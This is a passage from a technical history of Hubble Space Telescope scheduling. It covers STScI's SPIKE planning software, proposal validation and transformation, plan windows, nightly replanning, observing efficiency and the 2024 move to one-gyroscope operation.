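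Removing observations was a normal part of planning Hubble's schedule, because STScI deliberately accepted more than the telescope could make. It also let SPIKE produce a usable plan if somebody stopped the search at any point after the initial guess, since the program could take out the units still in conflict. Johnston described the removal technique as rather simple and wrote that the team had studied this last phase very little. The phase deserved more attention, because it determined which astronomers' observations were left out.

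Suitability matters less in this search than in the greedy strategies. According to Minton and colleagues, the network chose the week that violated the fewest strict constraints and used preferences only to break ties. The new method makes its initial guess the same way. A unit would go into a week with a suitability of 0.1 and no conflicts before a week with a suitability of 1 and one conflict. SPIKE could weight some constraints more heavily than others when counting conflicts, but STScI had so far weighted them all equally.

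### Tests of the search

Most of the evidence for these choices comes from SPIKE's developers. For the initial guess, they tried more than a thousand combinations of rules for picking the next unit and its week, running each several times on sample scheduling problems. The procedure above uses the combination that performed best, though Johnston did not report by how much. The developers also found that repairing the unit with the most conflicts first improved the results, and that moving from one repair to the next was more efficient than backtracking through possible repairs.

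Minton and colleagues reported that the new method was as effective as the network on representative data sets used for testing SPIKE, and about ten times faster. Part of the speedup came from switching the program from Lisp to C. They gave detailed results for the queens and coloring problems, but no figures for the quality of the Hubble plans.

Before putting either the network or the repair method into routine use, STScI tested both on nearly all the observing programs it had. On a Texas Instruments workstation, SPIKE could create a multi-year plan for 1,000 scheduling units, or about 5,000 exposures, in less than an hour. That was a realistic test of speed, though a full year of 10,000 to 30,000 exposures would have meant two to six times as many units. Miller and Johnston did not compare these plans with ones people had made.

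Another NASA space telescope, the Extreme Ultraviolet Explorer, offers a clearer comparison. Its observations usually lasted two or three days, so SPIKE could schedule a whole year without first dividing it into weeks. Before the telescope's launch, Johnston reported that SPIKE's repair methods had gained 20 days of observing time in a year, or more than 5 percent of the year, over the best method that built a schedule step by step. The gain for Hubble could have been quite different, because its observations were far shorter and SPIKE left their detailed timing to another program.

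The repair method was fast enough for STScI to run it many times on the same problem. Random choices take each run in a different direction, so one run getting stuck has little bearing on the next run's result. If each run had a 10 percent chance of producing a good plan, 20 independent runs would have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one. STScI adopted the best plan as its baseline, which planners then worked from.

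The team compared the plans by number of observations, total observing time and summed suitability, but a plan can score higher on one measure and lower on another. For example, replacing one long observation with three short ones raises the number of observations but may reduce the total observing time. Johnston did not give a formula for combining these measures, so the choice of a baseline could still depend on someone's judgment.

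At first, STScI had little chance to test the whole process. Soon after launch, astronomers discovered that Hubble's main mirror had the wrong shape, and many observing programs needed revision. By late 1991, STScI had used SPIKE only once to generate a true long-term plan, and otherwise used it to find observations for the schedule about two months ahead. STScI later adopted a different, stochastic search when it replaced fixed weeks with plan windows.

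### Assessments from outside STScI

By 1994, STScI had adapted SPIKE to about a dozen other telescopes on the ground and in space, according to Miller. Several of these versions were only prototypes, but two satellites were using SPIKE in flight.

Zweben, Davis and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center found a limit to the min-conflicts rule when they scheduled the work of preparing space shuttles for launch. Their paper, *Scheduling and Rescheduling with Iterative Repair* (1992), compared repair rules that used different amounts of information. Some information made the search much faster, but counting the conflicts that would remain after every possible move could take so much computing time that performance got worse. This was probably less of a problem for SPIKE's long-range planning, because there were only about 52 weeks in a year where a unit could be placed, and the program kept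 a running count of the conflicts in each.

The James Clerk Maxwell Telescope in Hawaii and the ALMA radio observatory in Chile both considered and rejected SPIKE, according to Frossie's (2003) notes for a talk, *Scheduling*. Frossie added that SPIKE's own developers were lukewarm about using it on the ground. Frossie did not give the two observatories' reasons, but argued that long-range scheduling in general was expensive to develop and either slow to compute or poor at rapid follow-up, and that nobody had shown it worked better for ground-based telescopes than choosing observations as conditions changed.

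The most detailed outside assessment came from the Gemini Observatory, which has telescopes in Hawaii and Chile. In *Gemini Automated Scheduler Trade Study*, Raaphorst, Miller and colleagues (2022) compared SPIKE with integer programming, genetic algorithms, simple hill-climbing methods and a greedy program called GreedyMax. (This is Bryan Miller, not Glenn Miller of STScI.) They objected that SPIKE was written in Common Lisp, which none of their software engineers knew well and which did not fit Gemini's other systems. They also found that only one of SPIKE's five scheduling algorithms considered the priority of observations, a strict requirement at Gemini.

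Gemini Observatory's *Pugh Matrix for Scheduler Trade Study* scored each method from −2 to 2 on every requirement, with the observatory's human schedulers as the zero point, and weighted the scores by importance. GreedyMax came first with 91 points, integer programming second with 62, and SPIKE last with −21. SPIKE got top marks for timing constraints and for handling targets of opportunity, but lost points because it could schedule only one site and could not update priorities while building a plan.

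These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The evaluators' notes describe eight of SPIKE's marks as unsure or unknown, and setting all eight to zero would raise its total to 2. The evaluators also doubted that SPIKE could stop one observation from following another too soon, although it had handled minimum separations since the 1980s. GreedyMax received a mark of 4 on a scale that ended at 2, and its developer, Bryan Miller, co-wrote the study. SPIKE would still be far behind if these problems were corrected.

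But the scores mainly measure how well each program suited Gemini. SPIKE and GreedyMax both scored zero for the quality of their schedules. When the weather changed, Gemini needed a new plan for the night within a minute, and GreedyMax took about ten seconds to produce one for both telescopes. A greedy method's mistakes also do less harm in a one-night plan than in one that commits a telescope for a year.

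Gemini's complaint about priority applies to Hubble too. In the search Johnston described, SPIKE used priority only when it had to remove an observation, not when it made the initial guess or chose repairs. An important observation could therefore end up in a poor week because a less important observation had taken a better week. It was still fairly safe from removal, since high-priority programs were supposed to fill only about 70 percent of the available time and there were usually supplemental observations to drop instead. The surest way for a planner to get an observation into a particular week was to commit it by hand and lock it in place before the search began.

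## Checking each observing program before it is planned

STScI checks each observing program separately before planning it alongside the others, because SPIKE cannot schedule an observation whose own requirements rule out every week. In the early 1990s, validation software first checked the file the astronomer submitted. Transformation then converted the file's exposures into scheduling units, and staff used SPIKE to see when each unit could run.

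### Validation

Astronomers wrote observing programs as text files, with a keyword and a value for each entry. They used set phrases to link exposures, for example to request one exposure after another or two at the same orientation. STScI's Remote Proposal Submission System (RPSS), in use since early 1986, included validation software that checked for typing errors, missing information and illegal values. Astronomers could run the software on a computer at STScI or download it, so they could correct mistakes before anyone at the institute saw the file.

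In another paper from the 1988 NASA proceedings, Robert Jackson and seven colleagues compared validation to a compiler, which translates a program and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Validation checked, for example, that the filter an astronomer had requested existed for the chosen instrument and operating mode. But validation could accept correctly written coordinates for the wrong star, just as a compiler accepts a correctly written program that does the wrong thing.

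Another tool looked for duplicate exposures. Ten thousand exposures make about 50 million pairs, far too many for people to compare, so the software matched positions and instrument settings and picked out a small number of possible duplicates. A scientist then judged each one, because an astronomer may have a good reason to repeat an observation, such as confirming that a star varies. According to STScI's *HST Proposal Implementation and Execution*, the institute now disallows any duplicate that the original proposal did not justify and takes back the observing time.

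### Transformation

A valid file still left out much of what the telescope had to do. Transformation supplied the rest, as Gerb, one of its developers, explained in *Transformation Reborn* (1991). The software first ordered the exposures to satisfy the astronomer's constraints. It then went down the list and grouped each exposure with the one before if this would make observing more efficient and nothing prevented it. Exposures with the same pointing and orientation formed a small group, and small groups that could use the same pair of guide stars formed a larger one. Larger groups that had to run back to back became a single scheduling unit.

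Transformation also added steps that an astronomer would not think to list, such as resetting an instrument or leaving time for people on the ground to analyze an image before the next exposure. It calculated how long Hubble would need to open shutters, move filters and read out data, and to find the guide stars again each time the target came out from behind the Earth.

These overheads could be far longer than the exposure. Jackson and colleagues gave the example of a lone one-second exposure with the Wide Field and Planetary Camera, which might need 10 minutes for turning the telescope, 12 for acquiring guide stars and 4 for reading out the data. A one-second exposure in the middle of a series with one of the spectrographs would take only a second.

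Overheads can make a reasonable request impossible. Suppose a target is visible for 51 minutes of each orbit and an astronomer asks for a 45-minute exposure. After 12 minutes of guide star acquisition, only 39 minutes remain. Transformation would try two exposures of about half the length, recalculate the overheads, and try three if either was still too long. It continued until the exposures fit or there were unreasonably many. Dividing the time could be awkward because many instruments accept only multiples of a fixed unit.

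When Transformation could not solve a problem, it listed the problem in a diagnostic file. For example, a group of exposures might be too long for an orbit and impossible to split, or an exposure might break one of Hubble's operating limits. Staff could override the software by editing its grouping of exposures and running it again, or by editing the instructions it wrote for the scheduling database.

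Checking Transformation itself was harder. The original version had almost 1,000 rules in more than 100,000 lines of code, and developers had to understand the whole set to predict which rule would run next. After STScI rewrote it in Lisp, other staff could sometimes understand the rules by reading them. This was valuable because a faulty rule could affect every observing program that met its conditions. The new version also recorded how often each type of problem occurred. Gerb's paper does not include these figures, although they would be the most direct evidence of what astronomers were getting wrong.

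### Inspecting the possible times

Staff then examined the scheduling units in SPIKE. An example screen published by Miller and Johnston has one window that covers six months and graphs the combined suitability for each exposure. A lower window enlarges a single exposure and graphs each of its constraints separately, including the Sun, the Moon and orbital viewing conditions. Staff could look through the separate graphs for the cause of a gap in the combined one. They could also click on a constraint to see its details and the observations it affected.

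SPIKE could find some faults without this inspection. One command checked for observations that could never run, either because their required order was circular (A before B, B before C, and C before A) or because the astronomer had asked for dates when the target was too close to the Sun. Miller also mentioned a feature for explaining unschedulable observations.

In a hypothetical case, an astronomer wants observation A in March, to coincide with ground-based measurements, and observation B 70 to 120 days later. The target is too close to the Sun to observe from May 1 to August 10, so SPIKE gives both observations a suitability of zero on every day of the year.

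The staff member looks at A first. The Sun and the astronomer's dates both allow March, so the problem must come from the link to B. Seventy days after March 1 is May 10, and 120 days after March 31 is July 29, so B has to run between those dates, but the Sun rules out that whole period. No date for A can therefore satisfy the link, and constraint propagation has reduced A's suitability to zero as well.

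SPIKE can detect that these requirements conflict, but it can't determine which one is wrong. If the astronomer typed 70 days instead of 7, correcting the error allows A on any day in March. If 70 was intentional, lowering the minimum to 50 days would allow A from March 1 to 11 and B from April 20 to 30. Raising the maximum to 170 days would instead allow A throughout March and B after August 10.

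### Errors in Cycle 0

STScI first used SPIKE for real observations in Cycle 0, which followed the initial tests of the telescope and was due to end in the summer of 1991. Cycle 0 combined tests of the instruments' scientific performance with observations by astronomers who had guaranteed time. NASA had already drawn up the timeline for the instrument tests, and STScI staff used SPIKE to verify it and to fit in the other observations.

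Miller and Johnston reported that Transformation and SPIKE found scheduling problems in these programs. Often the astronomer had accidentally entered requirements that contradicted each other. Validation could not catch this, because each requirement was legal on its own. Other problems appeared only when the software calculated accurate overheads and viewing conditions, as with the 45-minute exposure above. Miller and Johnston gave no count of the problems or of the programs affected. Their account is good evidence that the checks caught real mistakes, but it doesn't show how many the checks missed.

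People resolved the problems that the software detected. Sometimes a technical change is enough. For example, two short exposures may give the astronomer everything that the one long exposure originally requested would have. A technical change would not fix the March example, because the problem there is the Sun's position. Unless the 70 days was a mistake, the astronomer has to accept different timing.

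### Giving astronomers the same tools

Each of these corrections could delay scheduling, and astronomers learned of the problems only after submitting their programs. Miller and Johnston wanted the submission software to include planning checks, so that astronomers would get immediate feedback and late changes would cause fewer delays. Grouping exposures also took time. Transformation followed rules that astronomers could not see, and they often had to go back and forth with STScI several times to get the groups they wanted.

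*Observing with HST III* (McGrath, Durkin and colleagues, 1994) announced that, from Cycle 5, STScI would award time in orbits and astronomers would define their own visits. Each visit would last from the start of guide star acquisition until the telescope was ready to turn to another target. New software would show astronomers how their exposures fitted into each orbit. STScI introduced this software as RPS2 in 1995, according to Douglas's *RPS2 Proposal Submission Software*.

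RPS2 ran much of the institute's own software, including Transformation and part of SPIKE. Peterson and Younger's *Remote Proposal Submission 2 User's Manual* (1999) describes the scheduling report for a visit, which has a bar for each constraint and a bottom bar showing the dates that satisfy them all. An astronomer who had asked for the impossible pair of observations in March could have seen that the bottom bar was empty before submitting the program. A program with one target and one visit took about ten minutes to process the first time, and large programs could take more than half an hour.

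The astronomer's version of RPS2 could not check whether guide stars were available, so a visit that looked schedulable there might turn out to be impossible to schedule at STScI. It could also reject a visit that STScI could schedule. If an astronomer tried to submit a program with unresolved errors, a red warning appeared, and STScI would not process the program until the astronomer had discussed the errors with the Program Coordinator. If a fault in RPS2 had caused the errors, the astronomer could submit the program anyway, flagged as having problems, and the coordinator would advise on the next step.

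STScI later replaced RPS2 with the Astronomer's Proposal Tool (APT), which astronomers still use. The magazine Tech Briefs reported that advances in computers had made RPS2 obsolete and that APT would make preparing a proposal more intuitive. Letting astronomers run the checks should have reduced the number of errors that reached staff, but neither the 1994 announcement nor the 1999 manual includes figures on this.

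### Technical review

An observing program can pass every software check and still differ from what STScI approved. Program Coordinators make sure each program contains only the approved targets, instrument configurations, scheduling constraints and observing time, according to *Combined HST and JWST Operations* (Taylor, Abney and colleagues, 2020). They then resolve any remaining scheduling problems, which typically come from timing constraints.

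STScI does not do technical reviews of most proposals before awarding time, so it may discover at this stage that it has accepted an observation Hubble cannot make. *Phase II*, STScI's guide to submitting the detailed program, states that a program is not fully accepted until it is free of errors, any duplication conflicts are settled and the technical reviews are complete. Reviewers pay special attention to observations that are complex, experimental or potentially harmful to an instrument. Some programs also get a Contact Scientist, generally someone who helps calibrate the instrument the astronomer will use.

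Approval doesn't guarantee that an observation will succeed. If a program fits only one weekly schedule a year, the astronomer and STScI share the risk. If the observation fails, STScI may refuse to repeat it unless the astronomer relaxes the timing requirements.

### Protecting detectors from bright stars

Too much light can damage the ultraviolet detectors in three of Hubble's instruments. Safety mechanisms on the telescope protect them, but STScI also requires astronomers to check the field around each target, because a bright neighboring star can be as dangerous as the target.

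APT includes a Bright Object Tool for this purpose. It takes the target and exposure details from the observing program and looks up the surrounding stars in two catalogs, the second Guide Star Catalog and one from GALEX, a satellite that surveyed the sky in ultraviolet light. STScI's *10.4 Tools for Bright-Object Screening* explains that the Guide Star Catalog provides only two brightness measurements for most fields, so the tool has to make conservative assumptions about what type of star could have the measured color. For one instrument, STScI widened the search by 5 arcseconds in case Hubble pointed slightly off target. A star's catalog entry can also be misleading if its brightness varies greatly.

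A person makes the final judgment on whether a field is safe. STScI's *10.5 Policies and Procedures* for the Cosmic Origins Spectrograph requires a check of every exposure, even those used only to locate the target. Hubble will not observe a field unless the Contact Scientist is reasonably certain it is safe, so missing information about a star can be enough to stop an observation. The astronomer may be able to substitute an equivalent target. The policy probably excludes some harmless fields, but damaging a detector would be much worse. The astronomer leading the program remains responsible for staying within the limits, and STScI will not repeat an observation lost because of a violation.

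Observations of planets, comets and asteroids need a later check. These objects pass in front of different stars on different dates, so STScI clears the observations only after it has established when Hubble could make them.

### Observing the DART impact

Hubble also cannot point at some moving targets in its normal way. In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid. Alison Vick, who helped plan Hubble's observations of the impact, described the work in STScI's *Designing and Scheduling Telescope Observations*. Dimorphos was one of the closest targets Hubble had ever observed, and it was moving too fast for the telescope to rely on guide stars, so Vick planned to use only the gyroscopes.

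Another problem was that Hubble can track only in straight lines, but Dimorphos appeared to follow a curved path. The curve came from the asteroid's own motion combined with Hubble's orbit around the Earth, which changed the telescope's viewpoint and made Dimorphos shift against the background stars. Vick broke the observation into shorter pieces so that a series of straight lines would approximate the curve. Halving the length of a piece reduces its greatest distance from the curve to about a quarter of what it was.

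Some pointing error was unavoidable, so Vick consulted repeatedly with the astronomer leading the observations to determine how much he could accept. The plan included one observation before the impact and six more over nine and a half hours. Hubble got some usable data from all seven.

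## Keeping the long-range plan stable when its inputs change

STScI's ground systems were built on the assumption that most observing programs would not change after submission. The institute had expected changes to about 10 percent of proposals, but Johnston reported in late 1991 that the real rate was closer to 100 percent. For a year's pool of about 300 proposals, that meant revising nearly all of them instead of about 30.

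Astronomers had drawn up observing plans years before launch for a telescope with sharper images, and the misshapen mirror meant that many of these plans no longer made sense. Nearly every instrument also behaved unexpectedly in some way, and each surprise led to further revisions.

Programs kept changing after astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993. Giuliano (1998), in *Achieving Stable Observing Schedules in an Unstable World*, wrote that astronomers still reworked most proposals in response to other observations or to new knowledge of what Hubble could do. The telescope was also changing. For example, the motors that turned the solar panels had deteriorated, and acquisitions took less time. Such changes could alter the constraints on a program even when its astronomer had not revised it.

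Even a small revision could create a lot of work. A program might have hundreds of exposures at different stages of preparation, and staff who changed one part had to take the whole program back to the beginning. They could instead create a second program for the changed part, but then they had to track which pieces of the original were obsolete. Johnston described high stress on both the software and its operators, and advised the builders of future systems to plan for change from the start, even if this cost more at first.

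The revisions also left STScI short of programs that were ready to schedule, so SPIKE had produced only one true long-term plan by late 1991. Johnston expected enough programs to be ready for normal long-range planning by spring 1992.

### Why fixed weeks failed

In Hubble's first four observing cycles, each meant to last about a year, SPIKE assigned every unit to a single week. Giuliano, one of SPIKE's developers, judged that this had not worked, no matter how fully planners booked each week.

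If planners filled a week to capacity or below, the calendar builder had too little to choose from. Observations can add up to the right number of hours and still fit together badly, for instance because too many of their targets are in view while Hubble is crossing the South Atlantic Anomaly. If a scheduling unit dropped out, perhaps because its program had changed, there was often nothing suitable to fill the gap.

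Overfilling the weeks gave calendar builders more choice, but someone then had to replan whatever was left over. The 20 to 30 percent surplus that STScI planned in 1990 and 1991 turned out to be far too small. By 1994, Miller was reporting that keeping the weekly schedules full had taken an oversubscription of about 100 percent.

The size of the surplus strongly affects when an astronomer gets data. If all units are the same length, a 20 percent surplus means that at least one unit in six misses its assigned week. At 30 percent it is almost one in four, and at 100 percent it is half. If planners moved the leftovers to the following week, added new units to restore the 100 percent surplus, and gave every unit an equal chance, a quarter of the units would still be waiting after two weeks and an eighth after three. In practice, high-priority observations came first, but Miller wrote that the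 surplus made it impossible to predict reliably when an observation would happen.

Miller, McElroy and colleagues (1995) called the single-week strategy "unacceptably unstable" in a conference abstract. Miller considered the many revised programs a more important cause of disruption than problems discovered during weekly scheduling. But Giuliano's objection would apply even if no program changed. SPIKE worked with averages and left out the details of turns and orbits, so it could not determine which mixture of observations would make a good week. Fixed weeks would have been feasible only if SPIKE had taken many more of the weekly scheduler's constraints into account.

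Giuliano also considered doing without a long-range plan. STScI could have built each week's schedule on demand from all the available observations, but astronomers would have had no advance notice, and the easy observations would probably have gone first, leaving the hard ones to compete for time later. Scheduling a whole cycle in detail would have given everyone a date, but it would also have brought back the combinatorial explosion that SOGS could not handle, and changing one observation would have meant rescheduling the entire cycle.

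### Plan windows

Bullock, Martinez and Kinzel report in *Observing with HST V* that STScI began to rework its long-range planning in November 1993. The new method gave each visit a plan window instead of a week. SPIKE selects the plan window from part of the visit's constraint windows, the periods when all its physical and scientific constraints allow the observation.

For most visits, the plan window was eight continuous weeks. A tightly constrained visit might get a shorter window, or one made up of several short pieces within eight weeks. Hubble's orbital plane also takes eight weeks to rotate once, so a full window covers the full range of viewing conditions this rotation produces, although the developers did not give this as their reason for choosing that length.

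SPIKE balances the windows so that no period is assigned too much observing time. It also tries to spread out the visits that can "hide" the South Atlantic Anomaly, those whose targets are behind the Earth while Hubble crosses the anomaly. Among a visit's possible windows, it favors long ones and those in which the target is visible for more of each orbit, there is little stray light, and the roll angle is close to its best value.

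Giuliano illustrated the method with six observations whose windows overlap across eight weeks. In week 4, the calendar builder can choose among observations 1, 2, 3 and 5, whose windows are open. Suppose that only 1 and 3 fit. Under the old system, 2 and 5 would have missed their week, and a planner would have had to find them another. With plan windows, they remain available for week 5 if their windows are still open, and nobody has to change the long-range plan. If the window for observation 2 closes at the end of week 4, the calendar builder has a reason to schedule it first. *Planning and Scheduling Observations with Hubble and Webb* (Reid, 2025) reports that Hubble's schedulers still give preference to visits whose windows are about to close.

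The overlap gives the calendar builder more observations to choose from than a week can hold, without oversubscribing any week. Suppose that every visit has an eight-week window and is equally likely to run in any week of it, and that as much observing time enters the pool each week as leaves it. A visit then spends an average of 4.5 weeks in the pool, counting the week in which it runs, so the calendar builder has about 4.5 weeks' worth of observations to choose from. With four-week windows, the pool would hold 2.5 weeks' worth, still more than the two weeks' worth that a 100 percent oversubscription provided.

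The drawback is that astronomers get a less exact date. A plan that named one week was more useful for arranging simultaneous observations with another telescope, but only if the observation ran in that week, and under the old system it often did not. According to Miller, initial studies found that more than 95 percent of observations ran within their plan windows, even when the windows were only four weeks long. He did not say whether these studies were simulations or followed real schedules, and they were done before STScI put the method into full operation. They are good evidence that the idea was sound, but they do not measure how well STScI has kept to its windows since.

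### The nightly run

By 1998, SPIKE was recalculating the long-range plan every night to account for the day's changes to observing programs. The search method Johnston described in 1991 would have suited this poorly because it built whole plans from scratch using random choices. Each nightly run could have moved observations for no reason that mattered to an astronomer.

The nightly run instead uses the previous plan as one of its inputs, together with the current observing programs and the planners' search criteria. As Giuliano described it, the run has these steps:

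1. SPIKE separates the visits that already have plan windows from those that do not.
2. It copies the existing windows into the new plan, apart from the exceptions below.
3. For each visit without a window, it makes a greedy choice, taking the best window by the planners' criteria.
4. It then adjusts these new windows with a stochastic search, one that makes some of its choices at random, to even out the demand on resources.

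The first exception is for linked visits. Suppose visit B must follow visit A by 10 to 20 days. Until A has run, SPIKE can only estimate when B can run. If A runs on June 3, B has to run between June 13 and June 23, and SPIKE moves B's window to match.

The other exception applies when a visit's constraint windows change, either because the astronomer has revised the program or because Hubble's operating limits have changed. SPIKE calculates what share of the existing plan window still lies within the new constraint windows. If the share is above a set threshold, SPIKE keeps that part of the window and removes the rest. If the share is below the threshold, SPIKE either replans the visit from scratch or leaves it without a plan window and sets a status flag, depending on an option the user has chosen.

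For example, take a visit with a 56-day window from March 1 to April 25 and an invented threshold of 50 percent. If a new roll limit rules out everything after April 11, three quarters of the window remains, and SPIKE ends the window two weeks early. If the limit rules out everything after March 14, only a quarter remains, and the visit needs a new window.

These rules keep the plan stable but lower its quality. A visit keeps its window even if a change elsewhere has freed a better one, and new visits have to fit around those already in the plan. A window could also shrink gradually without crossing a 50 percent threshold. If each test compares the window only with its latest version, three successive changes that each remove a quarter would reduce 56 days to fewer than 24. Giuliano did not mention a safeguard against this. A planner looking at the window would probably notice, and a short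 window still gives the calendar builder more freedom than a single week did.

### Errors during the run

Giuliano described two problems that can arise in the nightly process, which handles thousands of visits. Loading a visit might cause an error or a crash, or the files SPIKE needs for it might not be ready. In both cases, SPIKE catches the problem, copies any existing plan window into the new plan, marks the visit's status field so that somebody can investigate, and continues with the other visits.

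Without this arrangement, one bad file could halt the night's planning, or a visit could disappear from the plan because of a fault unrelated to when it could be observed. But the window SPIKE keeps may be out of date, for example if an astronomer has just changed the target's position and the new files are not ready. The calendar builder could then select a visit that is no longer possible that week, unless a planner has dealt with the flag first or the weekly scheduling software detects the conflict.

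The flag therefore marks a problem that the software has found but cannot resolve. A person has to determine whether the cause is a mistake in the observing program, a missing file or a fault in SPIKE. Giuliano gave no figures for how many flags a typical night produced or how long they stayed open, so his paper doesn't show how much of the planners' time went to real errors and how much to late files.

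### Efficiency and SPIKE's share of it

Giuliano wrote that the process had helped Hubble sustain an efficiency of more than 50 percent, compared with a maximum of 35 percent in pre-launch estimates. Workman, Kinzel and colleagues (2000), in *Impact of observing constraints and unplanned events on observatory efficiency*, gave similar numbers but described the earlier one as a goal of less than 35 percent. The improvement is less remarkable if Hubble exceeded a goal rather than an estimated maximum. If 35 percent was the estimated maximum, the estimate was too low, and that error may have had little to do with the planning software.

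STScI defines observing efficiency as the fraction of total time spent acquiring guide stars, acquiring targets and exposing on them. Because guide star acquisition already counts towards efficiency, speeding it up can give an astronomer more exposure time without raising the figure. Choosing different targets can raise it substantially, and Workman and colleagues reported efficiencies above 60 percent when STScI concentrated on observing campaigns, such as the Hubble Deep Field, and on targets that the Earth does not block.

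The timing of the improvement also makes it hard to credit plan windows with most of it. *Observing with HST IV* (Miller, Blacker and colleagues, 1994) reported that an effort during Cycles 2 and 3 had raised efficiency by about 50 percent. This must be a relative increase, because *Observing with HST II* (Downes, Lucas and colleagues, 1994) put the average for the past year at well over 40 percent. A rise from 28 to 42 percent would match both statements. At the time, STScI was still assigning observations to single weeks and heavily overfilling those weeks. The 1995 abstract by Miller, McElroy and colleagues claimed only that plan windows would retain the efficiency of the existing schedules while making the plan stable.

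By Gainor's figures, Hubble's efficiency rose by a relative 27 percent in 1993 and a further 31 percent by 1998, or about 30 percent in each period. SPIKE is often credited with a 30 percent gain, but these increases don't establish that SPIKE caused them, and neither Miller's 1994 paper nor Giuliano's gives such a figure for the program.

People who worked on Hubble at the time attributed the success to many people and systems. Workman and colleagues credited more than fourteen years of experience and analysis by ground, flight, instrument and user support staff. Taylor, Chance and colleagues (2002), in *The Planning and Scheduling of HST*, listed SPIKE among the systems that STScI had improved, along with the guide star system, RPS2 and the weekly scheduling software. Hardware also affects efficiency. STScI's *HST Observing Efficiency*, written for Cycle 16, reported that efficiency fell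 from around 50 percent to below 45 percent when Hubble went from three gyroscopes to two.

None of these accounts describes a test that planned the same observing programs with and without SPIKE and compared the resulting weekly schedules, so SPIKE's share of the efficiency gain can't be isolated from them. The case for SPIKE is stronger on stability, because plan windows let planners fill each week and still give astronomers dates they could rely on. Keeping efficiency above 50 percent while telling astronomers roughly when their data would arrive was a real improvement, even if most of the efficiency gain had other causes.

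### The move to one gyroscope

The largest recent change to the plan's inputs came in 2024. A faulty gyroscope sent Hubble into safe mode on May 24, suspending science. STScI's *NASA to Change How It Points Hubble Space Telescope* (2024) explained NASA's June 4 announcement that the telescope would operate with one gyroscope and keep another in reserve. Engineers had prepared for one-gyroscope operation for more than 20 years, but nobody could be sure when it would be needed. That spring, STScI had told the reviewers choosing programs for Cycle 32 to assume three working gyroscopes.

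In the new mode, Hubble can acquire a target only when its star trackers, which point well away from the target, also have a view unobstructed by the Earth or Moon. The share of the sky available at any one time fell from 82 percent to about 50 percent, according to STScI's *HST Overview and Status*. Almost the whole sky is still accessible at some point in the year, so most programs remained possible, but often at different times or roll angles.

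A change like this affects constraint windows throughout the plan. SPIKE's rules for keeping old windows work best when only a few visits change each night, because the rest of the plan can stay the same. They help less when a large share of the windows may no longer be valid. People also had to revise the observing programs. STScI's *Hubble Transition to Reduced Gyro Mode* (2024) announced that, in the week of June 11, staff would begin contacting astronomers with active programs about changes they might need to make.

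STScI extended the planning interval to 24 months and warned that some visits might get windows after the end of their cycle or have their existing windows moved later. It also asked astronomers to remove any timing links and fixed orientations that their science did not require. STScI's *Scheduling Efficiency and Visit Orbit Limits* advises them to split up long visits, because visits longer than five consecutive orbits are now prohibitively difficult to schedule.

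Tight constraints affect other people's observations too. STScI's *Cycle31 TAC Talk HST Status* warned before the change that such constraints leave fewer flexible visits later in the plan that staff can bring forward to fill gaps. Scheduling is also harder because astronomers' favorite targets cluster in a few regions of the sky. Reid wrote that some programs will inevitably run a year or more late because a cycle's observations never fit neatly into 365 days.

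Even so, the telescope has lost less observing time than NASA expected. In June 2024, SpaceNews reported that Hubble's project manager, Patrick Crouse, forecast a drop from 85 to 74 in the number of orbits scheduled each week. By the end of that year, the number was above 70. STScI's 2026 status page gives an average of 83 orbits a week, compared with 84 in three-gyroscope operation. Carlberg's May presentation, *Hubble Space Telescope Status* (2026), gives about 81, compared with 82 to 84 before.

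Scheduling efficiency is now 50 to 55 percent. The earlier range was 53 to 58 percent according to STScI's status page, and 55 to 58 percent according to Watkins and Roman-Duval (2026) in *Fall 2025 Meeting of Hubble Space Telescope Users Committee (STUC)*. Watkins and Roman-Duval estimate the practical ceiling at around 60 percent.

The number of orbits understates the loss, because many orbits now contain less exposure time. An astronomer may get somewhat less data from the same number of orbits. Turning the telescope and acquiring guide stars take longer, and STScI has shortened observations to make them easier to place. It used to fit a visit's exposures to the best 30 percent of orbits. Now they normally have to fit in 70 percent, and a Program Coordinator can raise this to 100 percent for a visit that is especially hard to schedule.

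On the other hand, the change has removed one source of disruption. Workman and colleagues had listed safe modes among the unpredictable events that upset the long-range plan, and Carlberg reported that Hubble had not entered safe mode since the transition. Trouble with the Fine Guidance Sensors has partly offset this benefit. Failures to acquire or hold guide stars used to affect 2 to 4 percent of observations and now affect 5 to 10 percent or more. When STScI agrees to repeat a lost observation, planners have to find another window for it.

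## How planners adjust and override the long-range plan

In Cycle 0, planners had little reason to override SPIKE. NASA had already set the timeline for the instrument tests, and planners chose most of the other times by hand. They also used the greedy strategies, according to Miller and Johnston.

STScI expected automatic search to do much more of the scheduling in later cycles. Planners would then need ways to keep control of some decisions, and SPIKE provided several.

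### Controlling the search

Planners can restrict a greedy strategy to certain units by listing them or by giving SPIKE a selection criterion, such as high priority or tight constraints.

SPIKE could also divide the programs into groups, which planners scheduled one after another. Sponsler and Johnston explained that loading everything at once would put about 15,000 activities in memory. This would slow the work down, and a crash could wipe out a finished schedule. SPIKE instead recorded how much of each week's resources one group had used and passed the figures to the next. If the high-priority programs had taken 30 hours of a week with room for 40, the supplemental programs would start with 10 hours.

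SPIKE never passed these figures from the supplemental group back to the high-priority group. Planners therefore had to finish the high-priority group before starting on the supplemental one, and reschedule in the same order. If a planner later moved a high-priority unit into a week that supplemental units had already filled, the high-priority group's records would not show that the week was full.

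Planners can also commit a single unit to a week by hand. The repair method moves units that have conflicts, so a planner who wants a unit to stay where it is despite a conflict can lock it, alone or as part of a set. According to Johnston, the search does not move locked units until somebody unlocks them.

Locking one unit into a week can force another off the plan. In the earlier example with four units and three weeks, this would have happened if planners had locked A into week 1, where its suitability was highest.

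### Forcing an observation onto the plan

Johnston wrote that the most common kind of rescheduling began with one observation that had to go on the plan, even though it would disrupt others. SPIKE had a tool for this called conflict-cause analysis. The planner forced the observation into a week, and SPIKE displayed the constraints this violated and the other observations involved. The planner could then return the conflicting observations to the unscheduled pool, one at a time or as a group.

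In the four-unit example, each week has room for 10 hours of exposure and 10 gigabits of data. The search put B in week 1, A and C in week 2, and D in week 3. Suppose a new unit, E, has to run in week 2 because a ground-based telescope will be observing the same star. E needs 4 hours and 3 gigabits.

A and C already fill week 2 exactly. When the planner forces E in, the week goes 4 hours over its exposure limit and 3 gigabits over its data limit. A and C are the conflicting units, and removing either one makes enough room.

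If the planner removes A, A can go only into week 1, where it needs 6 hours but B already uses 5 of the 10, so either A or B has to stay off the plan. If the planner removes C instead, C can go only into week 3, where C and D together exceed the data limit by 1 gigabit. The planner can force C into week 3, remove D, and put D in week 1, where it fits exactly alongside B.

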